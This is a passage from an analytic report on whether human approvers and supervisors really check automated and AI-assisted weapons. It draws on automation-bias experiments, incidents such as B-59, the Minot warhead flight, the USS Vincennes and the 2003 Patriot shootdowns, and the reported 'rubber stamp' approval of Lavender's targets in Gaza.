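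Skitka reports that professional pilots flying in pairs at NASA made the same errors, though that study had no solo pilots for comparison. In another experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline-type pilots fly a simulator with modern automated displays, and some later "remembered" cues that would have confirmed a wrong decision but had not been there. Operators may therefore give investigators honest but false accounts of what was on the screen.

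*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), a study from Berlin, measured how much people checked an automated system. The 36 participants, nearly all of them students, did three jobs in a simulated chemical plant, one of which was to verify an automatic controller by opening the raw data behind its decisions. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of 144 decisions, while people who thought a partner shared the job checked 85. Counting every decision that at least one member checked, pairs averaged 125, which was not significantly better than one person alone.

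The pairs lost most of their advantage because each member checked fewer decisions than someone working alone. Two people who each checked 85 decisions at random would have covered about 119 between them, so the pairs wasted little effort by checking the same ones. If both members had checked as many as people working alone, they would have covered about 137. The controller never failed during the experiment, though, so the results show how diligently people checked but not how well they would have detected a failure.

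A follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included automation failures. People working in pairs each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined results were no better than one person's. The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance instead of the team's.

The first checker can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected them. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and people who followed the robot found 3.3. Those who followed the robot said they had tried hard, and they still looked at nearly the whole board, so a log of their eye movements or clicks would not have revealed that they were missing more defects.

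The table compares the pairs in these studies with what two independent people would have achieved.

| What people had to catch or check | One person misses | Two independent people would miss | Pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for a mock patient | 91% | 83% | 67% |
| Wrong drug for a mock patient | 46% | 21% | 0% |
| Rare letters, without seeing the partner's marks | 60% | 36% | 29% |
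| Decisions of an automatic controller | 22% | 5% | 13% |
| Flight events that the aid did not announce | about 31% | about 10% | no significant improvement |

Pairs did well when they had to examine the drug or the image directly, but poorly when they had to check a machine that was nearly always right while doing other work. Supervising an automatic weapon is much more like the second task.

### One person watching a machine

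During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols missed submarines they should have seen. Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having servicemen watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally took a double step. He found in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that they missed markedly more of the double steps after the first half hour. A supervisor who has watched an automatic weapon work correctly all night is in a similar position. Rare targets are also easier to miss, and Cymek notes that airports insert fake threats into baggage scans for this reason.

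In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a later review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving a weapon's target recognition gives its supervisor fewer errors to catch, but the supervisor probably also catches a smaller share of them.

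A supervisor who notices a problem still has to work out what is happening. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when they felt ready. They took about 2 to 26 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers could need up to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. The slowest drivers in the first study were under no pressure and would have hurried in an emergency. But they only had to resume a familiar skill, whereas a weapon supervisor has to judge whether an unfamiliar object is a legitimate target. The spread matters more than the average because a veto window that suits the typical supervisor will be too short for the slow ones.

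One person may also supervise many machines. A common estimate of how many vehicles one operator can manage, called fan-out, divides the time a vehicle can run unattended by the time it then needs from the operator, and adds one. If each drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can manage 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 drones. The estimate holds only if the drones need attention one at a time, and when they are under attack, several will need it at once.

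Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain's *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007) tested the limit with 42 US Navy personnel, who redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight toward urgent targets. With 16 missiles, their performance and their awareness of the situation fell significantly. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy about 70% of the time, which fits the earlier calculation for a workload of 75%. However, the missiles needed only occasional redirection, so the study doesn't show how many drones a person could supervise if each needed a judgment about its target.

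Few experiments compare approval with supervision directly. In one, Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002) had operators control one, two or four simulated drones that searched for targets. The operators flew them by hand, approved the computer's proposals, or let the computer go ahead unless they objected. Approval gave the best performance overall. This suggests that supervision isn't always more efficient, but the operators had at most four drones and rarely ran out of time to approve.

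### Following advice from AI

In most armed forces, AI now advises people on targets more often than it attacks by itself. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment on how people respond to such advice, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had up to 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

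People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on the AI most. They changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder or when they learned that the adviser had been tested extensively.

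The curve measures how often people followed advice, whether it was good or bad, so those who followed it least did not necessarily make better decisions. It is least certain for the people who knew most about AI, because only 25 participants answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, because the task was hard for ordinary people. In practice rounds without time pressure, they got 53% right, when guessing would have given 50%.

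In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the original sample who were of similar age and had gone to university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds and the civilians in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

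The cadets' advantage seems real, since it remained after adjusting for accuracy in practice. Its cause is less clear. The cadets scored higher on knowledge and experience of AI, but neither these scores nor trust in AI significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. Cadets also got 77% right in practice, against 52% for the civilians, and took the test three years after the civilians did. Military training, selection or a greater interest in aircraft may have helped.

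Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. That figure looks too high because the "rejections" appear to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if a participant switched answers, and the number of rounds in their analysis is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with any AI advice.

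Evidence from real decisions is rarer. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a trial in which a judge received an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly chosen bail cases. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse, so the judge's involvement mattered in that court. The trial covered only one judge and one rather simple risk score, so it can't settle whether the same is true of a modern targeting system.

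Recent results are discouraging for designers who hope that people will catch an AI's bad advice if the AI explains it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations barely changed how much people relied on the AI. Showing how certain the AI was did help, but people still tended to follow it when it was wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the style of explanation affected how often people relied on a prediction but not how accurate their decisions were. The most persuasive style also slowed them down considerably, even though timing began only once the full text was on the screen. An approver with 30 seconds to decide could therefore do worse with a fluent paragraph in favour of a target than with no explanation.

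Agreement among several AI systems does not amount to several approvals either. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AIs on three tasks. People made more accurate decisions with a small panel than with a single AI, but larger panels brought no further gain. When the panel was nearly unanimous, people relied on it too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, and wide disagreement confused people. If a targeting display combined five programs that had learned from the same data, operators would trust their agreement more than they should.

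A second human opinion also has drawbacks. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three experiments in which people saw another person's opinion next to an AI's recommendation. They followed wrong AI advice less often but also ignored correct advice more often. When they could choose whether to ask for the second opinion, they still followed wrong advice somewhat less often, without ignoring correct advice more often. Similarly, in the children's hospital, the checks that nurses chose to make were associated with fewer errors than the checks they had to make.

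### Remedies and what they cost

Warning people about automation bias takes little effort and partly works. In Skitka's crew study, students who learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce these errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the display. None of the training reduced omission errors, probably because a missing alert doesn't prompt even a trained person to check anything, as a wrong instruction can. Training should therefore help approvers more than supervisors who are waiting for something to go wrong.

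Accountability has to feel real to the person to have an effect. When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The individual feedback in the 2018 Berlin study is better evidence, because the researchers decided who expected it. An armed force could do something similar by scoring each supervisor separately in exercises that include planted errors, since scoring only the crew would give each member a reason to leave the work to the other.

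Another approach forces people to think before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to make their own decision first, some had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

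The aircraft experiments already included this remedy, since every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Their results may therefore understate how often people follow a targeting display that shows the recommendation first. A 30-second wait would use up the whole veto window in the earlier example of a ship under missile attack. Armed forces have time for such a wait when they approve an area and a class of targets in advance, or when a planned strike is hours away. In those cases, hiding the first officer's decision from the second adds hardly any time.

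Designers can reduce the delay by imposing it selectively. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested systems that respond to how much the user trusts them, for instance by offering supporting explanations when trust is low and inserting pauses when it is high. This reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance. In combat, though, the system would have to estimate an operator's trust correctly within seconds, and a pause at the wrong moment could get people killed.

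A system can also leave out the recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, describes a shift toward systems that organize the relevant information and let the clinician draw the conclusion. A targeting display could similarly show an aircraft's speed, height, route and radio signals without labelling it hostile. Operators would decide more slowly, and less accurately wherever the software classifies better than people do. But two operators would no longer start from the same, possibly wrong, label.

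### From students, nurses and pilots to weapon crews

Students are the weakest substitutes because they have perhaps an hour's practice, no responsibility for anyone's life and little reason to care about a gauge. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people without teaching experience followed wrong AI advice about tutoring more often than experienced tutors did. The West Point results also suggest that experience can help. A trained crew would probably do better than the students in the flight simulator, and crews who have drilled together may speak up sooner than two strangers.

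But the results with professional pilots show that expertise does not remove the problem. Laboratory conditions are also easier than war in one important respect, because the automation often makes errors. The aid in Skitka's first study was wrong or silent on about one event in eight, and the aircraft adviser was wrong half the time. If a weapon misidentifies one target in 1,000, its crew may never have seen it fail. The work on reliable automation suggests that such a crew will check less than the students did.

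Nurses resemble weapon crews in other ways. They work under a written rule, with real patients, tired colleagues and seniority to consider, and they have repeated the same check hundreds of times. Their behavior is a good guide to what happens to a two-person rule in daily use, such as routine maintenance on nuclear weapons, where there is no enemy and usually enough time. During a missile attack, however, fear and noise affect both people at once and a refusal could get them killed, so nurses are a poor guide to what a crew would do. No ethical experiment can reproduce those conditions, although realistic exercises can come closer than a laboratory.

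An armed force could run a much more useful test than any of these. It could put qualified air-defence crews in their usual simulator, randomly assign them to work with one or two operators and to either approve each engagement or supervise automatic firing, and hide a few misidentified airliners among hundreds of genuine missiles. Crews would have to work full shifts without knowing that the errors were coming. The researchers should count the missiles that got through as well as the airliners shot down.

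## Investigated incidents: what approvers and supervisors did

Real crews have faced situations that experiments can't reproduce. In 1962 the officers of a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo. In 2007 American airmen flew six missiles across the United States without knowing they carried nuclear warheads. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Official investigators examined the three American cases soon afterwards, but accounts of the submarine incident depend mostly on what a few men remembered decades later.

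### B-59, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers surrounded the Soviet diesel submarine B-59 in the Sargasso Sea and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Some sailors also threw hand grenades, which, according to the National Security Archive, they packed in toilet-roll tubes so that they would sink close to the hull before exploding. The destroyers' crews did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Its batteries were nearly flat, the temperature inside was between 45 and 60 degrees Celsius, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow.

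In the usual story, Savitsky wanted to fire the nuclear torpedo, the political officer Ivan Maslennikov agreed, and Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, refused. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives this account and says all three had to consent, but adds that the details are controversial. In this account, Arkhipov's refusal was decisive only because the quorum was 3-of-3, since a 2-of-3 quorum would have authorized the launch.

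Both the rule and the vote seem to come from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, a newspaper report on a 2002 conference in Havana, credits him with saying that firing needed three officers' approval and that two were in favour. But Orlov's account published the same year, *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, mentions neither. In it, Savitsky furiously orders an officer to make the torpedo ready, then consults Arkhipov and Maslennikov and decides to surface. The rule has somewhat better support than the vote, because Svetlana Savranskaya, who runs the Archive's Russian programmes, also says that two other officers would have had to confirm a launch order.

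Other submariners remembered different instructions. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, recalled an admiral telling the captains to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans put a hole in the hull, above or below the waterline, or if Moscow ordered it (quoted in Stricker, 2023, *Cuban Missile Crisis*). On a third submarine, B-130, the officer responsible for the torpedo told his captain that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

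These rules could all have existed together, since a captain with permission to fire might still have needed other officers' consent. Whatever the formal rule was, each captain also had to persuade the officer who slept beside the submarine's nuclear torpedo and carried the only keys for loading it.

The witnesses also disagree about what happened that night.

| Witness | Where he was | What he reported |
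|---|---|---|
| Arkhipov | On the bridge | Searchlights and gunfire from an aircraft stunned the captain, who then saw that the shots were going past |
| Orlov | Inside B-59 | Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied under water, then calmed down and surfaced |
| Ketov | On another submarine | Savitsky called for the torpedo on the surface, and Arkhipov stopped him |
| Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, torpedo officer and navigator | Inside B-59 | Savitsky called for the torpedo twice, once under water and once on the surface |

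The version with two orders comes from the historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, which Peace News summarizes. After B-59 surfaced, an American patrol aircraft flew low over it, firing its guns to one side and dropping flares. Savitsky thought this was an attack and called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer then got stuck in the narrow hatch with his searchlight. Arkhipov was still on the bridge and saw an American destroyer signalling an apology for the aircraft by lamp. He called to Savitsky to stop.

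Accounts also differ on how far the preparations went. According to the National Security Archive, Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. In the Peace News version, the crew afterwards closed the torpedo tube doors, which implies they had begun to carry out the order.

In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a 1997 talk in Moscow, Arkhipov claimed no credit. He said the searchlights came on one to three seconds before the guns fired and blinded everyone on the bridge, so Savitsky could not give any orders. But he also said Savitsky could have dived by instinct, and that once the submarine was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or around it.

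Arkhipov's silence about his own part is weak evidence against the usual story, because he had reasons to say less than he knew. He was angry at the journalist who had published the story in 1995 and thought the article was meant to discredit the Soviet armed forces. Other evidence against the story comes from Burr and Blanton, who reported in 2002 that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. But Ketov, one of those commanders, told Savranskaya ten years later that Savitsky had.

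Savitsky probably called for the nuclear torpedo at least once, since three men on board remembered it. Arkhipov probably helped to calm him, though this is less certain. The two-to-one vote is the least certain part of the story. If the crucial moment came on the surface, a colleague's shout stopped Savitsky before any formal request for consent.

Arkhipov had the advantage of a clear view of the lamp from the bridge, which Savitsky lacked. The blocked hatch may also have given Arkhipov time to act on what he saw. Under water, all the officers had breathed the same bad air, heard the same explosions and had no news from Moscow, so their judgments were highly correlated. The American notice explaining the signals may not have helped. The captains said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), although Peace News reports that B-59 did.

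Arkhipov's position also helped. He had the same rank as Savitsky and a senior post in the brigade, so he could contradict the captain more easily than a junior officer could. Sherwin stresses in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* that Arkhipov was on that submarine only by chance.

The incident probably didn't lead the Soviet Navy to change its rules for consent, because its leaders may never have heard of it. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 doesn't mention any such event on B-59.

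### Minot to Barksdale, August 2007

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which was to fly them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement. Each wing carried six missiles on a pylon. All twelve should have been inert, but the six on one pylon had nuclear warheads.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, four groups of people should have noticed the error. Minot's ground staff missed several chances while they took the pylons out of storage, moved them and attached them to the aircraft. An officer in the B-52's crew had to make the last check before takeoff, by looking at the missiles and confirming that they were the right ones. He inspected only one pylon, which happened to carry the inert missiles.

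None of these people faced an enemy or had to decide in seconds. The bomber stood at Minot overnight before it left. Anyone could have told the missiles apart by looking through a small window in each casing. But the staff relied on an informal schedule that did not show the pylon's true status, and Minot stored nuclear and inert missiles in the same bunker.

The case helps test whether the four checks were independent. Suppose each group had a 10% chance of missing a wrong pylon, the figure Swain and Guttmann would normally have given the inspector in their factory. Four independent groups would all miss it once in 10,000 times. With high dependence, each later group would miss it 55% of the time when the earlier groups had, so all four would miss it about once in 60 times. High dependence therefore makes the failure about 170 times as likely as independence does.

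That comparison strongly suggests that the checks were dependent, but does not prove it. Even independent checkers would eventually have let a wrong pylon through if Minot's staff had pulled one thousands of times over the years, though that many errors seems very unlikely. Each group might also have missed far more than 10% of errors. For example, the officer who looked at only one of the two pylons would have missed a wrong one half the time, even if he inspected his pylon perfectly.

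The dependence seems to have come from a shared belief that the missiles were inert, and each group could assume that the one before it had checked. The two-person rule and the guards around nuclear weapons apply only to weapons that people know to be nuclear. Because the crews thought they were handling dummies, these safeguards against a lone saboteur were not applied and did not stop an honest mistake about what was on the pylon.

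At Barksdale the missiles sat on the ramp for another nine hours. The crew that came to unload them followed its procedure and discovered the warheads, about 36 hours after the loading. These airmen had also expected inert missiles, so that expectation alone did not make the error impossible to catch. They were the last checkers in the chain and the most independent, because they worked at another base and had not picked up Minot's shortcuts.

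The Defense Science Board (2007), a panel that advises the Pentagon, looked for systemic causes and made 16 recommendations. Larry Welch, a retired general who had once commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles, led its task force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2008 that the Air Force's nuclear inspections had become too narrow in scope to show whether units were ready.

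The Air Force issued new handling procedures and later created Global Strike Command to run its nuclear bombers and missiles. The Air Force's civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its top general, Michael Moseley, resigned in June 2008, partly because of the flight. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson) examines the flight together with another incident, in which the armed forces mistakenly sent classified missile components to Taiwan instead of helicopter batteries. In that case too, people had passed along a package based on what they believed it contained.

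More checking was only part of the answer. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* describes a follow-up review three and a half years after the flight. The reviewers saw progress but also some serious remaining problems, and they recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. This fits Sagan's warning about redundancy, though the quality of each inspection matters more when a unit has fewer of them.

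### USS Vincennes, July 1988

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread the evidence after looking at it for several minutes, whereas the Minot crews did not look at it. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

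The ship's Aegis air-defence system had tracked the Airbus correctly. Its recordings show a plane climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members in the combat information center reported a fast aircraft descending toward the ship and sending a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, but no recorder picked up that code from the airliner. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* compares the recordings with the crew's reports.

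Investigators thought the false code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, picked up because an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield after the airliner moved away. Once someone had announced an F-14, others interpreted the altitude and speed as consistent with one. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, suspected that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data played a large part. Several crew members later described readings that are not on the tapes, much as pilots in Mosier's simulator remembered cues that had not been there.

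The display made this easier because the large screens showed where the aircraft was but not whether it was climbing. To check, an operator had to read the altitude on a smaller screen and compare it with an earlier reading. Some later analysts suspect that a change of track number added to the confusion. The system gave the airliner a new number during its approach, and the old one went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have heard accurate figures for the wrong plane. If so, the system's information was correct but unsafe to use in a hurry.

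Captain Will Rogers had to approve the shot, so a human was in the loop. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his comments on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That is far longer than the veto windows in the earlier examples. But Rogers was also directing a gun battle, and his ship was turning so sharply that loose equipment fell in the combat center.

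Rogers did not decide alone, either. Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who coordinated the ship's air defence, passed him the crew's reports. The Pentagon faulted Lustig for not adequately verifying them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Rogers also radioed his superiors at the regional headquarters that he intended to shoot, and they agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first. The ship sent several warnings, but the airliner did not answer. The headquarters had no separate view of the plane, so its consent depended almost completely on the crew's mistaken reports.

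The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, which tracked the same aircraft, formed a more independent judgment. He decided it was non-hostile and turned to other matters seconds before the Vincennes fired. He had no vote in the decision to fire, and his judgment did not reach Rogers in time. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, which probably made it easier to read the screen calmly. A rule requiring the Sides's consent might have saved the airliner, but the two ships would have had to communicate quickly during a battle.

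Crowe explained that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed to establish that the aircraft was *not* joining the attack, and Rogers treated that lack of proof as a reason to fire. Under an approval rule, doubt is supposed to stop a shot. The captain had to approve the engagement, but in his mind it would go ahead unless somebody cleared the plane. An armed force can therefore have a human in the loop and still fire by default unless someone intervenes, as it would with a human on the loop.

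Rogers had reason to fear waiting. The year before, the frigate USS Stark had failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft in the same waters, and two missiles killed 37 of its sailors. Rogers first planned to shoot when the airliner was 20 miles away, but he held his fire until it was about 9 miles away.

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody was disciplined, and Carlucci withdrew the one censure that the investigators' superiors had proposed. Improving the displays addresses the problem more directly than testing operators, because it makes the right answer easier for anyone under stress to see.

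In the inquiry, American officers investigated an American ship when the United States and Iran were close to war, and they put much of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly near a battle. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, which the public version of the report had not made clear. For these reasons, the recordings of the flight are more trustworthy than the Pentagon's account of who was responsible for the shootdown.

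The case is a reason not to treat human judgment as the standard that machines must meet. A simple program that never fired at a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code would not have shot down Flight 655. It would also not have fired at an attacker who had learned to imitate an airliner, which is one reason navies leave such decisions to people.

### Patriot batteries, March and April 2003

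During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries defended troops and bases against ballistic missiles. A Patriot's radar and computer find and classify objects in the air, and operators in a truck watch the results on screens. An operator must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The two fatal mistakes of 2003 seem to have happened in different modes.

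On the night of 22 March, by British time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in self-defence and killed the pilot and navigator. Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* is the British summary of the inquiry. It lists several causes:

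- The programmed description of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, so a descending aircraft could match it.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, without the crew knowing, and did not answer the Patriot's electronic challenge.
- The rules for self-defence against such missiles were not strict enough to protect a friendly aircraft.
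- The battery had no voice or data link to its headquarters and so could not see the wider air picture.
- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

FlightGlobal writes that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which means that it was working without its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The operators had about a minute to decide. They saw a symbol for an incoming missile and no friendly reply, and they had nothing else to check the symbol against. They could have stopped the attack by waiting, since the British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, waiting might have killed the battery's crew.

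Their approval therefore added little to the computer's classification, and gave the Tornado hardly more protection than a stop button that nobody pressed.

After that accident, commanders restricted how the batteries could fire. But on 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that radars had produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The launchers were on standby, which should have prevented any launch. An officer ordered the crew to make them ready, apparently as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

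The officer ordered the launchers out of standby to prepare for a decision on whether to fire, but the order itself started the attack. A veto is of little use to a supervisor who does not know which action will start the attack. A two-person rule for bringing launchers out of standby would have helped only if both people had known which mode the system was in.

In a third incident, a Patriot tracked an American F-16. The pilot, who also mistook a friendly system for an enemy, attacked and destroyed the Patriot's radar. Nobody was hurt.

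The Defense Science Board (2005) judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles but concluded that its operators should have had more control. The system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq it encountered few missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, or more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles that Patriots appear to have shot down. When friendly aircraft are that common, the better default is to wait for approval, unless the system almost never confuses an aircraft with a missile.

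The board also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors, neither of which was a new problem. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as "puzzled" that the identification problem had never received enough support for a robust fix.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, led the Army's study of the human side of the accidents. He objected to the idea that a person controls the weapon just by sitting at the console. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that automation changed the operators' job from fighting to supervising, which people do badly over long periods, and that the Army did not train them for the change. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

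He found that crews were not vigilant enough and, relatedly, that they trusted the system without knowing when it was likely to be wrong. He recommended redesigning the operators' role so that they could actually supervise, and training crews to a much higher standard through varied, realistic exercises instead of fixed drills. An Army briefing supports his point about training. Operators had practised mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and their ability to keep track of friendly aircraft had deteriorated, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

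The Army had good reason to fear a missed missile after 1991, and it trained its crews accordingly. In February of that year, a Patriot at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Ding (2024) discusses the failure in an article on military software accidents. A small timing error had grown while the computer ran for about 100 hours, until the system was looking for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. The operators could not have approved or vetoed anything, because the system never showed them a target.

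It later changed the Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. Hawley's argument implies that such changes can't be enough by themselves, because crews tend to check a system less when it is more reliable.

### What case histories cannot show

Hawley's study for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of Patriot engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft. This matches two aircraft in eleven engagements, if the other nine were against missiles. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The system looks much safer when the same two accidents are counted per friendly flight, at roughly one in 20,000, though many of those flights never came near a Patriot. For a commander deciding whether to let the system fire automatically, the 18% is closer to the right figure because it measures what happens when the system fires.

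The other cases lack even a rough denominator. Nobody knows how many pylons Minot's crews checked correctly, or how often captains in the Gulf assessed an unidentified aircraft and held their fire. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents alongside the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. All of these cases are failures, because nobody opens an inquiry when an airliner lands safely.

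Averted disasters usually leave no record. The people who know about one may have reasons to hide it, as B-59's commanders did for almost 40 years. A crew may also not realize that it has prevented one. If a second officer's question reveals that an unknown aircraft is an airliner, the crew may log only a routine identification. If a rule stopped nine out of ten wrongful attacks, the record would then include only the one it failed to stop.

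B-59 became famous because the story has a hero, but one success can't show how many other officers in Arkhipov's place would have agreed with their captain. The incident therefore doesn't establish that a third officer's consent makes nuclear weapons safe.

To measure how well the Patriot's operators supervised it, investigators would need to know how often the system labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and how often the crew rejected the label. The operators may have missed the only two false labels that could have led to a launch, or they may have missed two out of a hundred and caught the other 98. The public accounts of the two shootdowns are compatible with either.

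## Observed use: people approving AI-assisted strikes in recent wars

Most military AI in recent wars has recommended targets and left the strike to a person. Israel used such systems in Gaza and the United States used one in Iran, so both countries can say they had a human in the loop. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, a news site, and Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. According to the article, the UN talks on autonomous weapons leave out such systems because the UN definition requires one system to both select and strike a target. It therefore matters whether the person's approval is a real check.

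Approval is a check only if it blocks a larger share of the bad targets than of the good ones. With b as the share of recommended targets that are bad, and a and r as before (the chances of approving a bad target and of refusing a good one):

share of strikes that are bad = b × a / (b × a + (1 − b) × (1 − r))

Suppose 10% of the proposed targets are bad. If an officer refuses 5% of the bad targets and 5% of the good ones, 10% of the approved targets are still bad, even though regular refusals appear in the log. If the officer instead refuses 90% of the bad targets and 5% of the good ones, that share falls to about 1%.

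### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

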